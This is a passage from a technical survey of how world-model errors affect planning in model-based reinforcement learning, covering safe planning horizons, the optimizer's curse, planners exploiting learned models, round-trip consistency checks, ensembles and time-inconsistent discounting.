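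The derivation is short. Let J be a policy's real value and Ĵ its predicted value. Suppose that J(π) exceeds J(π′) by more than ε, and that Ĵ(π′) exceeds Ĵ(π) by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)] + [\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')] > 2\varepsilon$$

Each bracket is the model's error about a single policy, so neither can exceed B. A bad reversal is therefore possible only if B is greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest effective horizon with a guarantee:

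$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is about 4 steps at δ = 0.1, 11 at δ = 0.01 and 33 at δ = 0.001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon about eightfold over this range, and nearly tenfold when the model is already very accurate.

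A longer horizon gives the prediction more steps at which to go wrong and leaves more reward to lose after each mistake, so the possible damage is roughly δh² while errors are small. Keeping the damage below a fixed ε requires h to stay below about √(ε/δ), which the paper offers as a rule of thumb.

The rule assumes that ε stays fixed as the horizon grows. Designers who care about proportional losses might instead tolerate a reversal worth 10% of the largest possible total, h. Substituting ε = 0.1h into the same bound gives h = 1 + 1/(9δ), so the horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy.

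| Error per step δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |

### What the guarantee leaves out

The h in the theorem describes how heavily the objective discounts later rewards, so the safe horizon is not the number of steps an agent should plan. The theorem compares two complete policies, each followed forever, in a problem with finitely many states and actions. It does not directly show how well an agent will do if it replans after every observation.

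The bound is also a worst-case result. The paper compares it with the largest real reversal in several three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10. In one pair of models with δ = 0.81, the bound is 8.79 and the largest real reversal is 0.66. In another pair, δ is smaller, at 0.64, but the largest real reversal is 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. So δ alone isn't enough to determine which of two models is more dangerous.

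Two earlier examples show how crude δ can be. The map with one missing wall has δ = 1, the highest possible value, even if every other square is correct, because at one square the predicted next state never occurs. The parking robot on the sloping floor also has δ = 1, because it always lands one unit beyond the predicted position and total variation counts a small miss the same as a large one. Yet replanning keeps that robot within one unit of its target.

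Other researchers have used measures that suit such cases better. Lobel and Parr point to earlier work that counts a small miss as a small error, in environments where nearby states lead to nearby states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) deals with errors confined to certain places. Its method learns how much error accumulates around each state and shortens the planning horizon only where the model is poor.

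### Shorter plans when data are scarce

The safe horizon suggests that an agent with a poor model should plan less far ahead, even if its designers care about the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had already reached this conclusion by a different method in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separated the discount factor in the designers' objective from the planner's, and asked which planning discount gives the best real results when the agent estimates its model from limited data.

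Jiang and colleagues explain the harm from long planning horizons as overfitting, similar to how a statistical model with too many adjustable parts fits the accidents of its data. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so the best policy doesn't depend on the transition model. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition model, so there are more ways for errors in the estimated model to lead the planner to a bad one. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of potentially optimal policies never shrinks as γ grows. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated the growth on randomly generated problems and found it gradual, so designers can use γ to adjust the size of the set in small steps.

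For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss from planning with horizon h when the designers' horizon is h* becomes

$$(h^*-h) \;+\; 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{p}}$$

Here n is the number of observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_h| is the number of candidate policies. The bound holds with probability at least 1−p. Its left-hand term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the designers' own, and it disappears when the two horizons match. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with h and falls with more data.

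The formula is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. With h* = 100, ten states, two actions, fifty observations of each pair and p = 0.05, it allows a loss of more than 140 at h = 10, although the loss can't exceed 100. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, all with a true discount factor of 0.99, and drew 1,000 data sets for each problem and each amount of data. As the planning horizon grew, the loss fell from a high value to a minimum, then rose again. The best planning discount increased with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 on average, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with the designers' horizon of 100.

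They found a similar pattern in a planner with a perfect simulator. The planner sampled 5,000 to 100,000 possible futures for each decision in a large game, and always did best at an intermediate search depth that increased with the number of samples. Limited search therefore seems to have a similar effect to an inaccurate model.

It isn't clear how widely the advice to use shorter horizons applies, since random ten-state problems have few rewards that require long preparation. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) supports shorter horizons, especially when the agent sees only part of the state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that other work has found low discount factors harmful in some settings. A robot that plans three steps ahead can't plan for a delivery that takes twenty unrewarded moves to reach, unless its terminal value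 already accounts for the delivery.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers commonly train a world model to predict well on average over recorded experience, but the agent then uses the model to choose actions. Researchers call this objective mismatch.

Suppose a robot has one of two maps of a warehouse with a hundred squares. The first map is 99% accurate, and its only error is the missing wall in aisle A. The second is 90% accurate, with ten errors, all in a storeroom that the robot has no reason to enter. The first map's error adds six moves to the robot's first delivery, while the second map's errors add none. Accuracy averaged over recorded trips can be even more misleading than accuracy averaged over squares if the robot has never used aisle A, because the missing wall then doesn't affect the score.

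Errors can also be widespread but harmless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a model made by mixing the true transition probabilities with 30% random movement. Its predictions are wrong by up to 0.14 in total variation, yet it correctly ranks the policies compared in the example. The random movement weakens the effect of every action without changing which action is better.

One response is to judge a model by its effect on the calculation of values. In planning, a Bellman update replaces the estimated value of a state with the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. Under the value equivalence principle, two models are equivalent if they produce the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value estimates, even if they differ in every other way. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, takes a similar approach.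 According to Zidan and colleagues, its learned model predicts only the quantities relevant to planning.

Value equivalence has its own weaknesses for an agent that might drift. The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and value estimates, and a planner may consider a policy outside that set. A model trained this way may also omit anything the reward doesn't measure. If the robot's reward counts only deliveries, the model doesn't have to represent the scratches the robot leaves on the floor. If designers later add a penalty for scratches, a model that omits them can't predict them.

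### What competence at long goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals need more than a little knowledge of their environment, even if a planner can succeed with a model that is wrong about most things.

A goal in their theorem is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1−f times the best achievable chance, where f is its failure rate. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

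$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}$$

The method relies on goals that offer a choice. For example, a robot could be asked to get a sticky door open either more than 30 times in 100 tries or 30 times or fewer. It must commit to one of these with its first action, and a competent robot picks the more likely outcome. Repeating the question with other numbers shows where its choice switches, and from that number we can infer how often the door opens. The robot's policy therefore contains this information, even if nobody gave the robot an explicit model.

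This is consistent with value equivalence because how much of the model must be accurate depends on the range of goals. A robot needs an accurate map of the storeroom if it may have to reach any square, but not if it only ever delivers to the packing station. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

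The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. Few real assignments meet these conditions. The competence condition may matter less than it appears to. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents violated it by failing completely at some goals of every length, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n.

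The theorem guarantees only modest accuracy compared with what long-range planning needs. For a transition with even odds and an agent with f = 0.5, the bound is 1/√(n−1). Competence at goals with 101 subgoals therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.1, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 10,000 subgoals. If every transition had two outcomes, the safe horizon for ε = 1 would be 4 steps with errors of 0.1 and 11 steps with errors of 0.01. Agents that rarely fail have to be more accurate than these bounds require. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans with the model its policy contains, so a separate planning component could use a worse one.

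Relative to the true probability, the possible error is largest for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same agent with 101 subgoals could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability. It could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence, however much damage the event would do.

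## Why a search for good plans finds the model's mistakes

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a model can be about any one policy. But a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. This happens even if the model underrates plans as often as it overrates them.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three routes are equally good for the warehouse robot, and its estimate of each route's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot takes the route with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 above the route's true value.

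James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be the true values and ṽ the estimates, let i* be the option with the highest estimate, and let i′ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

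The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than i′, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i*. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left is at least zero.

Disappointment grows with the number of options. It reaches 1.54 for ten equally good options in the table Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 paper. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Planners that sample action sequences often score thousands of them before each move.

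If all the routes are equally good, the one the robot chooses is worse than estimated on average, but the robot loses nothing by choosing it. When the true values differ, the robot can choose a worse route. With three routes worth −1, 0 and 1, it picks the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate for the chosen route is 0.54 too high on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. With the routes two units apart, the robot picks the best one 92% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

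The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. If the robot's model understates the battery drain by the same amount on every route, every score is too high but the order of the plans doesn't change. The missing wall is worse because it raises only the scores of plans that use aisle A.

More data reduce chance errors, but they may not help if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts test the model on data they didn't use to fit it. The treatment that the model predicts is best can still have an arbitrarily large predicted benefit and no real benefit.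 This happens because the optimization selects a treatment level where data are sparse, and the accuracy measured on the historical data doesn't apply there.

### Why rich policy sets always contain a reversal

An overrated plan matters most when it displaces a better one, as in the reversed rankings that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls model exploitation. Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π when the transitions follow model T. For a given reward, models T and T′ are exploitable on a set of policies if it contains π and π′ such that

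$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If T is reality and T′ is the world model, an agent choosing between these two policies will choose the worse one.

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies contains an open set, with two exceptions. The result doesn't cover a model that gives every policy in the set the same value, or two models that rank all the policies in the same order. Containing an open set means, roughly, that the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in those probabilities.

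The proof compares the gradients of the true and predicted values. Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, p for slowing down at a corner and q for checking its grip before a lift. For small changes, the true value rises by 3 for each unit of p and by 1 for each unit of q. In the model, these rates are swapped, with 1 for p and 3 for q. If p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.2, the true value changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, while the predicted value changes by 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The new policy has a higher true value than the old one but a lower predicted value, so the two are a reversed pair.

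A step like this exists wherever the two gradients are nonzero and point in different directions. Avoiding a reversal therefore requires the gradients to point in the same direction at every policy where neither is zero. The paper proves that the two models then rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so what holds in a small region of the policy space extends to the rest.

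Restricting the agent to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies within some ε of the best, does not prevent reversals. In the second case, if ε refers to true values, choosing the wrong policy of a pair reduces the true value by at most ε.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but a planner can still choose the right policy. In the example, raising either probability is good both in the model and in reality, so if nothing else limits the robot, the best policy in both is to set p and q as high as possible. The model's error matters once the robot has to trade one against the other. If it has time for only one precaution, checking the grip scores higher in the model, although slowing down is worth three times as much in reality.

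Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem about reward hacking in 2022, but their proof doesn't carry over to world models. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because an early move affects which states the agent visits later.

The two problems also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. For any reward function and almost any such list, another reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by giving equal value to two policies that the first ranks unequally. Designers could therefore hope to make an imperfect reward safe by restricting the agent to a short list of approved policies. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee a safe imperfect world model, and it leaves open what conditions would. The guarantee behind the safe horizon avoids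 this difficulty because it allows small reversals.

### Planner overfitting

Researchers noticed the problem long before this theorem. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, they described controllers as "exploiting" models before deep learning, and the phrase "model exploitation" became established after work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019.

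*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treated it as a form of overfitting, following the work by Jiang and colleagues on shorter horizons. The paper considers a planner that may choose only from a restricted set of policies. Its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

$$\big(\text{loss from the restriction}\big) + 2\,\big(\text{largest model error for any policy in the set}\big)$$

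A larger set of policies reduces the first term because it may contain better ones. It can also increase the second, because it may contain a policy for which the model's predictions are badly wrong.

Discounting later rewards more heavily is one way to shrink the set. The paper's second method is to plan as if the agent would take a random action some fraction ε of the time. This lowers the score of a route that works in the model only if every move goes as predicted. On random ten-state problems, intermediate values of ε gave the best real results, and the best value fell as the amount of data increased. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor.

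### A longer search and a worse plan

These results suggest that searching harder in a fixed model could make an agent perform worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on publicly released world models, borrowing the idea of an adversarial example from image recognition. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier labels it a cat, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks that the classifier rates 99% likely to be a tabby cat. A planner likewise adjusts a series of actions until the model predicts success.

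Tian and colleagues used the world models DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Like the model in Alrasheed and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, each predicts image features that the planner compares with those of a goal image. Each prediction covers a block of five actions. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. In the Cube task, a robot arm moves a cube.

The main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and kept the best 30 each time. The second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also samples sequences but gives more weight to those with better scores. Researchers usually execute only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, starting from the same position each time.

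On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. On Cube with LeWM, success declined from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom from 80% to 77%.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems on which its final plan fails, out of those for which it had a working plan at some iteration. On Wall, CEM had a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, and its final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%.

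| Task and world model | Solved problems that CEM's final plan failed | Solved problems that MPPI's final plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall (DINO-WM) | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall (JEPA-WM) | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Cube (LeWM) | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| TwoRoom (LeWM) | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| Reacher (LeWM) | 64 of 137 (47%) | not tested |
| PushT (LeWM) | 15 of 178 (8%) | not tested |
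| PushT (JEPA-WM) | 3 of 48 (6%) | not tested |
| PushT (DINO-WM) | 0 of 46 (0%) | not tested |
| PointMaze (DINO-WM) | 0 of 50 (0%) | not tested |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A planner whose plans only just succeed or only just fail would lose some problems by chance. But on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failed plan that replaced it, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

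The two highest rates come from an unusual error in the recorded Wall data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both distances, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. Its score on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same error. The planner found plans with very large actions that looked right only because of this error. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate dropped from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%.

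Better average accuracy did not always lower the adversarial rate. A technical correction to the TwoRoom model cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

One safeguard is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how well each score separated plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

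The predicted cost was almost useless, scoring 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, because the planner had already pushed it down for both successful and failing plans. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A plan can therefore fail even when the model predicts an ordinary future for it. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

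On Wall, many failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the training range reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% under the same limit because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans appeared in their true costs. On Wall, this share fell from 85% at iteration 10 to 44% at iteration 20. Early in the search, predicted costs differ mostly because some plans are better than others. Once the search has discarded the poor plans, the remaining differences come largely from model error, and the planner keeps using them to choose between plans.

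### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, adds a second network alongside the world model. The world model predicts the next state from a state and a block of actions, and the second network infers the actions that led from one state to the next.

Suppose a plan contains commands that add up to 10 units of movement. The world model predicts the resulting state, and the second network looks at the predicted change and infers commands adding up to 5. The mismatch suggests that the prediction is inconsistent with the way actions and states went together in the training data. The check squares each mismatch, averages over the blocks to give a residual r, and adds it to the planning cost:

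$$\tilde c = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r$$

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, and σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration. Dividing ĉ by σ puts both terms on the same scale, so β alone sets the strength of the penalty.

The network predicts only the sum of the five actions in a block. Moving left and then right can lead to the same place as moving right and then left, so two states don't determine the order. In TwoRoom the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

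The check works if the bad plan's residual exceeds the good plan's by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for the bad one, so it doesn't have to identify every bad plan. On Wall, it raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the faulty labels. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, where success rose from 56% to 94%. Planning took at most about 3% longer with the check.

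All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved, and five of the improvements were statistically significant. On Reacher, where the actions are torques on a robot's joints and their effects don't simply add up, the gain was small, from 37% to 41%. None of the six planners with low rates improved significantly, and some did worse. CEM with JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, fell from 67% to 52%. A penalty against exploitation can also push the planner away from good plans, which is a reason to measure the adversarial rate before adding one.

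A long enough search may also begin to find bad plans that pass the check. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% after 30 iterations to 65% after 60. Doubling the iterations did not cause a comparable drop on Cube or TwoRoom.

### What replanning recovered

In these experiments the agent carried out a whole plan without observing the scene again. Replanning from new observations helped only a little on Cube, raising CEM's success from 64% to 70%. The round-trip check reached 79% with a single plan and 81% with replanning. Fixing the search therefore helped more than observing again. A new image shows the planner where the cube really is, but the planner still ranks its next plans with the same model, so it can again choose a plan that the model wrongly scores well.

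The Cube test allowed only two plans per episode, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent replans after every action. On Wall, replanning nearly eliminated the gap between plain CEM (88% success) and CEM with the check (89%). But the standard procedure on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans begin to get worse.

### Planners that were equally over-optimistic

A stronger optimizer doesn't always exploit its model's mistakes more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners that steer a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching any hazard. All used the same kind of learned model and replanned at every step.

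CEM and MPPI searched by sampling, while the new method, successive convex programming, uses the model's gradients. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem, moves to the solution and repeats. Younger suspected this method might exploit model errors more than sampling does, because it moves directly towards plans with a higher predicted return.

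Younger subtracted the return the robot received from the return predicted for each plan. The predictions were too high for every planner, on average by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with thirty-step plans. Younger attributes this to the terminal value, which he had deliberately fitted towards the better outcomes in the data. If the terminal value overrates all plans by a similar amount, their ranking doesn't change.

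More sampling didn't produce a collapse like the one on Wall either. In the easier of two tasks, Younger gave the sampling planners 128 times as many sequences. MPPI's average return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, and the share of its episodes with a safety violation went from 23% to 24%. For CEM, that share rose from 18% to 26% and the average return fell slightly. In the harder task, both planners got higher returns with little change in violations.

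This is evidence against the idea that any additional search makes plans worse. It is weaker evidence that the planners weren't exploiting the model at all, since they may all have exploited it to the same extent. Younger had no unoptimized plans for comparison and trained only one model for each setting. The samplers also ran six rounds per decision, compared with 30 in the main experiments by Tian and colleagues.

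The learned model was also better at flagging danger than the scores on Wall and Cube suggest. It included an estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, and each plan had to keep that distance from shrinking too fast. Between 93% and 98% of violations came soon after a plan that had failed this test in the model. The planners had found no plan that passed, and they executed the best one they had because Younger's system has no fallback.

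### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate ṽ has an error with standard deviation σ, the adjusted estimate for normal distributions is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\tilde v - m)$$

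Suppose routes are typically worth 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The robot estimates a familiar route at 10 with an error of 1, and an untried shortcut at 12 with an error of 3. The adjusted values are 9.6 for the familiar route and 9.2 for the shortcut, so the robot should take the familiar one. Choosing by adjusted values removes the expected disappointment if the probabilities are right but, as Ben-Haim points out, it is hard to know where to get them.

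Developers often estimate a learned model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of predictors trained on the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The predictors usually agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. The planner can average their predictions, subtract a penalty for disagreement, or do both. MOReL, a 2020 method by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, goes further by adding dead ends to the model wherever a transition is too uncertain, so that plans using those transitions score badly.

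Averaging helps most when the predictors make independent errors. Averaging five predictors with independent, equally large errors divides the standard deviation of the error by √5. The predicted score of the best-looking of a thousand equally good plans is then about 1.4 too high instead of 3.2. If half of the error variance is common to all five predictors, the excess is still about 2.5. The disagreement penalty can't detect this common part because the predictors are all wrong in the same way.

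On Wall, Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors and penalized disagreement among the five. Success rose from 39% to 61%, still well short of the 76% they got with the round-trip check. This may be because predictors trained on the same faulty position labels can learn the same wrong rates of movement. Similarly, if all the models in an ensemble have the same wrong form, they may all make the mistake that form imposes.

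The penalty also becomes part of what the planner optimizes. A plan now scores well if its predicted outcome is good and the predictors agree about it, so the search favours plans on which they agree by accident. Adding predictors makes such accidents rarer, but a longer search is more likely to find one.

Too much caution also causes failures. Younger varied the safety margin, the extra distance that plans had to keep from hazards. The combined planner starts successive convex programming from a sampled plan. In the task with more obstacles, its share of episodes with a violation fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with margins of 10 or 20 centimetres, but rose to 43% with a margin of 50 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, the planner had more trouble finding a plan that met the requirement, and it moved even when it found none.

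## Plans that are postponed forever

An agent can receive no reward even if its world model is perfect and its search always finds the best plan. This can happen when the planning window moves forward with every step, because each new plan may put off the useful action by one more step.

### Always stopping at the next step

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a small example. At each step, an agent can either stop and collect a single payment or continue and receive nothing for that step. Stopping at step t pays t/(t+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent knows all of this. At each step, it considers only the rewards from that step and the next, and it weighs them equally.

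At step 1, stopping yields a reward of 1/2 and waiting one step yields 2/3, so the agent plans to continue now and stop at step 2. At step 2, its window covers steps 2 and 3. Stopping now yields 2/3 and stopping at step 3 yields 3/4, so it continues again. The reward for stopping one step later is always slightly larger, so the agent never stops and never receives any reward.

The agent correctly predicted what each action would lead to, and it observed nothing unexpected. But at every step it wrongly predicted that it would stop at the next one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe time inconsistency in general as a result of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. Teel's controller also never reached the second half of its plan, but only because small disturbances kept pushing it off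 course, whereas the two-step agent fails to reach it even without disturbances.

Other agents do better with the same rewards. Suppose an agent cares equally about every step up to the tenth and not at all about later ones, which Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime. It waits until step 10 and collects a reward of 10/11. Its horizon gets shorter as the end approaches, so each new plan agrees with the last. However, designers have to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

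An agent that discounts geometrically, with discount factor γ, also stops. With γ = 0.9, stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 as seen from step 1, so the agent plans to stop at step 3. At step 3, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent stops as planned.

Receding-horizon control with H = 2, γ = 1 and no terminal value weighs rewards exactly as the two-step agent does, which is one reason terminal costs matter so much in control. Board-game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble in games, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

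### Which agents keep to their plans

Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, some number $\alpha_k$ satisfies

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t \ge k$$

As time passes, the agent can scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it can't change their proportions.

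Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. Conversely, suppose the ratio between the weights on two later steps is different for the agent at step k than for the agent at step 1. Then we can choose a payment at each of those two steps so that the agent at step 1 is indifferent between them, while the agent at step k prefers one. Making the other payment slightly larger gives the two agents opposite preferences.

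The two-step agent fails this test. At step 1, it gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0. At step 2, it gives them both the weight 1, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1. The agent with a fixed lifetime passes because the weight it gives each step never changes.

The economist Robert Strotz found an important special case half a century earlier. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), a person decides how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider at any moment. The weight they give future pleasure depends only on how far away it is. Strotz showed that the person will stick to the original plan only if this weight falls at a constant rate, as in geometric discounting. Suppose that in 1956 the person decides how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The decision will still look right in 1957 if the relative weight of the two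 years hasn't changed.

The general theorem leads to the same result. If weights depend only on delay, moving forward one step shifts every weight by one place. Consistency requires the shifted weights to be a multiple of the original ones, so each weight must be a constant fraction of the one before it.

Lattimore and Hutter's version also allows weights that depend on the agent's age. This permits fixed lifetimes and power discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight $t^{-\beta}$ no matter when the agent evaluates it. An agent that uses power discounting becomes more far-sighted as it gets older but never changes its plans.

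### What a small inconsistency costs

Rounding errors in a computer could make a geometric discounter slightly inconsistent, so it matters whether a tiny inconsistency can also lead to endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it can't. They measure the distance $D_{k,j}$ between the weights used at two steps by adding up the absolute differences over all steps from the later of the two onwards. The agent's loss, judged by its weights at step 1, is then at most

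$$\varepsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}$$

Here t is the first step at which the original best plan has at most ε of its value left to collect. If the weights change little from one step to the next, the loss is small.

Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9, ignores everything beyond the next fifty steps and can earn between 0 and 1 per step. The formula limits its loss to about 0.1 out of a possible total of almost 10. With a two-step window, the limit is 3.1, which is useless because two steps can be worth at most 1.9. But these limits are for the worst case. In the stopping problem, an agent with a two-step window and γ = 0.9 still stops at step 3, because discounting within the window is enough to make it prefer stopping to waiting.

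The bound can't be improved much in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the present step and equal weight to every later step before a deadline. It can start receiving an income at any time, but starting one step later always makes the income slightly better. The agent keeps postponing until almost nothing is left to collect, so its loss nearly reaches the bound. Strotz notes in a footnote that a person whose weights rise with delay would become a miser, always saving for a purchase and postponing it.

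### A procrastinator that knows its environment

An agent's preferences can be inconsistent over time even if it discounts later rewards gradually instead of ignoring everything past a fixed horizon. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, a reward at delay d has the weight 1/(1 + κd). With κ = 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the $100 is worth more (100 against 55).

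*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides et al., 2017) tested such an agent in a simulated environment. The agent had an exact model of the environment, so any failure had to come from its planning. At every step, it could choose an action that gave a reward of 4 or a second action that gave nothing at first. Taking the second action six times in a row gave a reward of 1,000. The agent planned ten steps ahead by sampling possible action sequences.

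With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now, then take the second action six times and collect the 1,000. It made the same plan again after each small reward, so it never started on the six actions. Lamont and colleagues counted 200 time-inconsistent actions. The agent collected 792, while an agent that always took the second action collected 33,000 over 200 steps.

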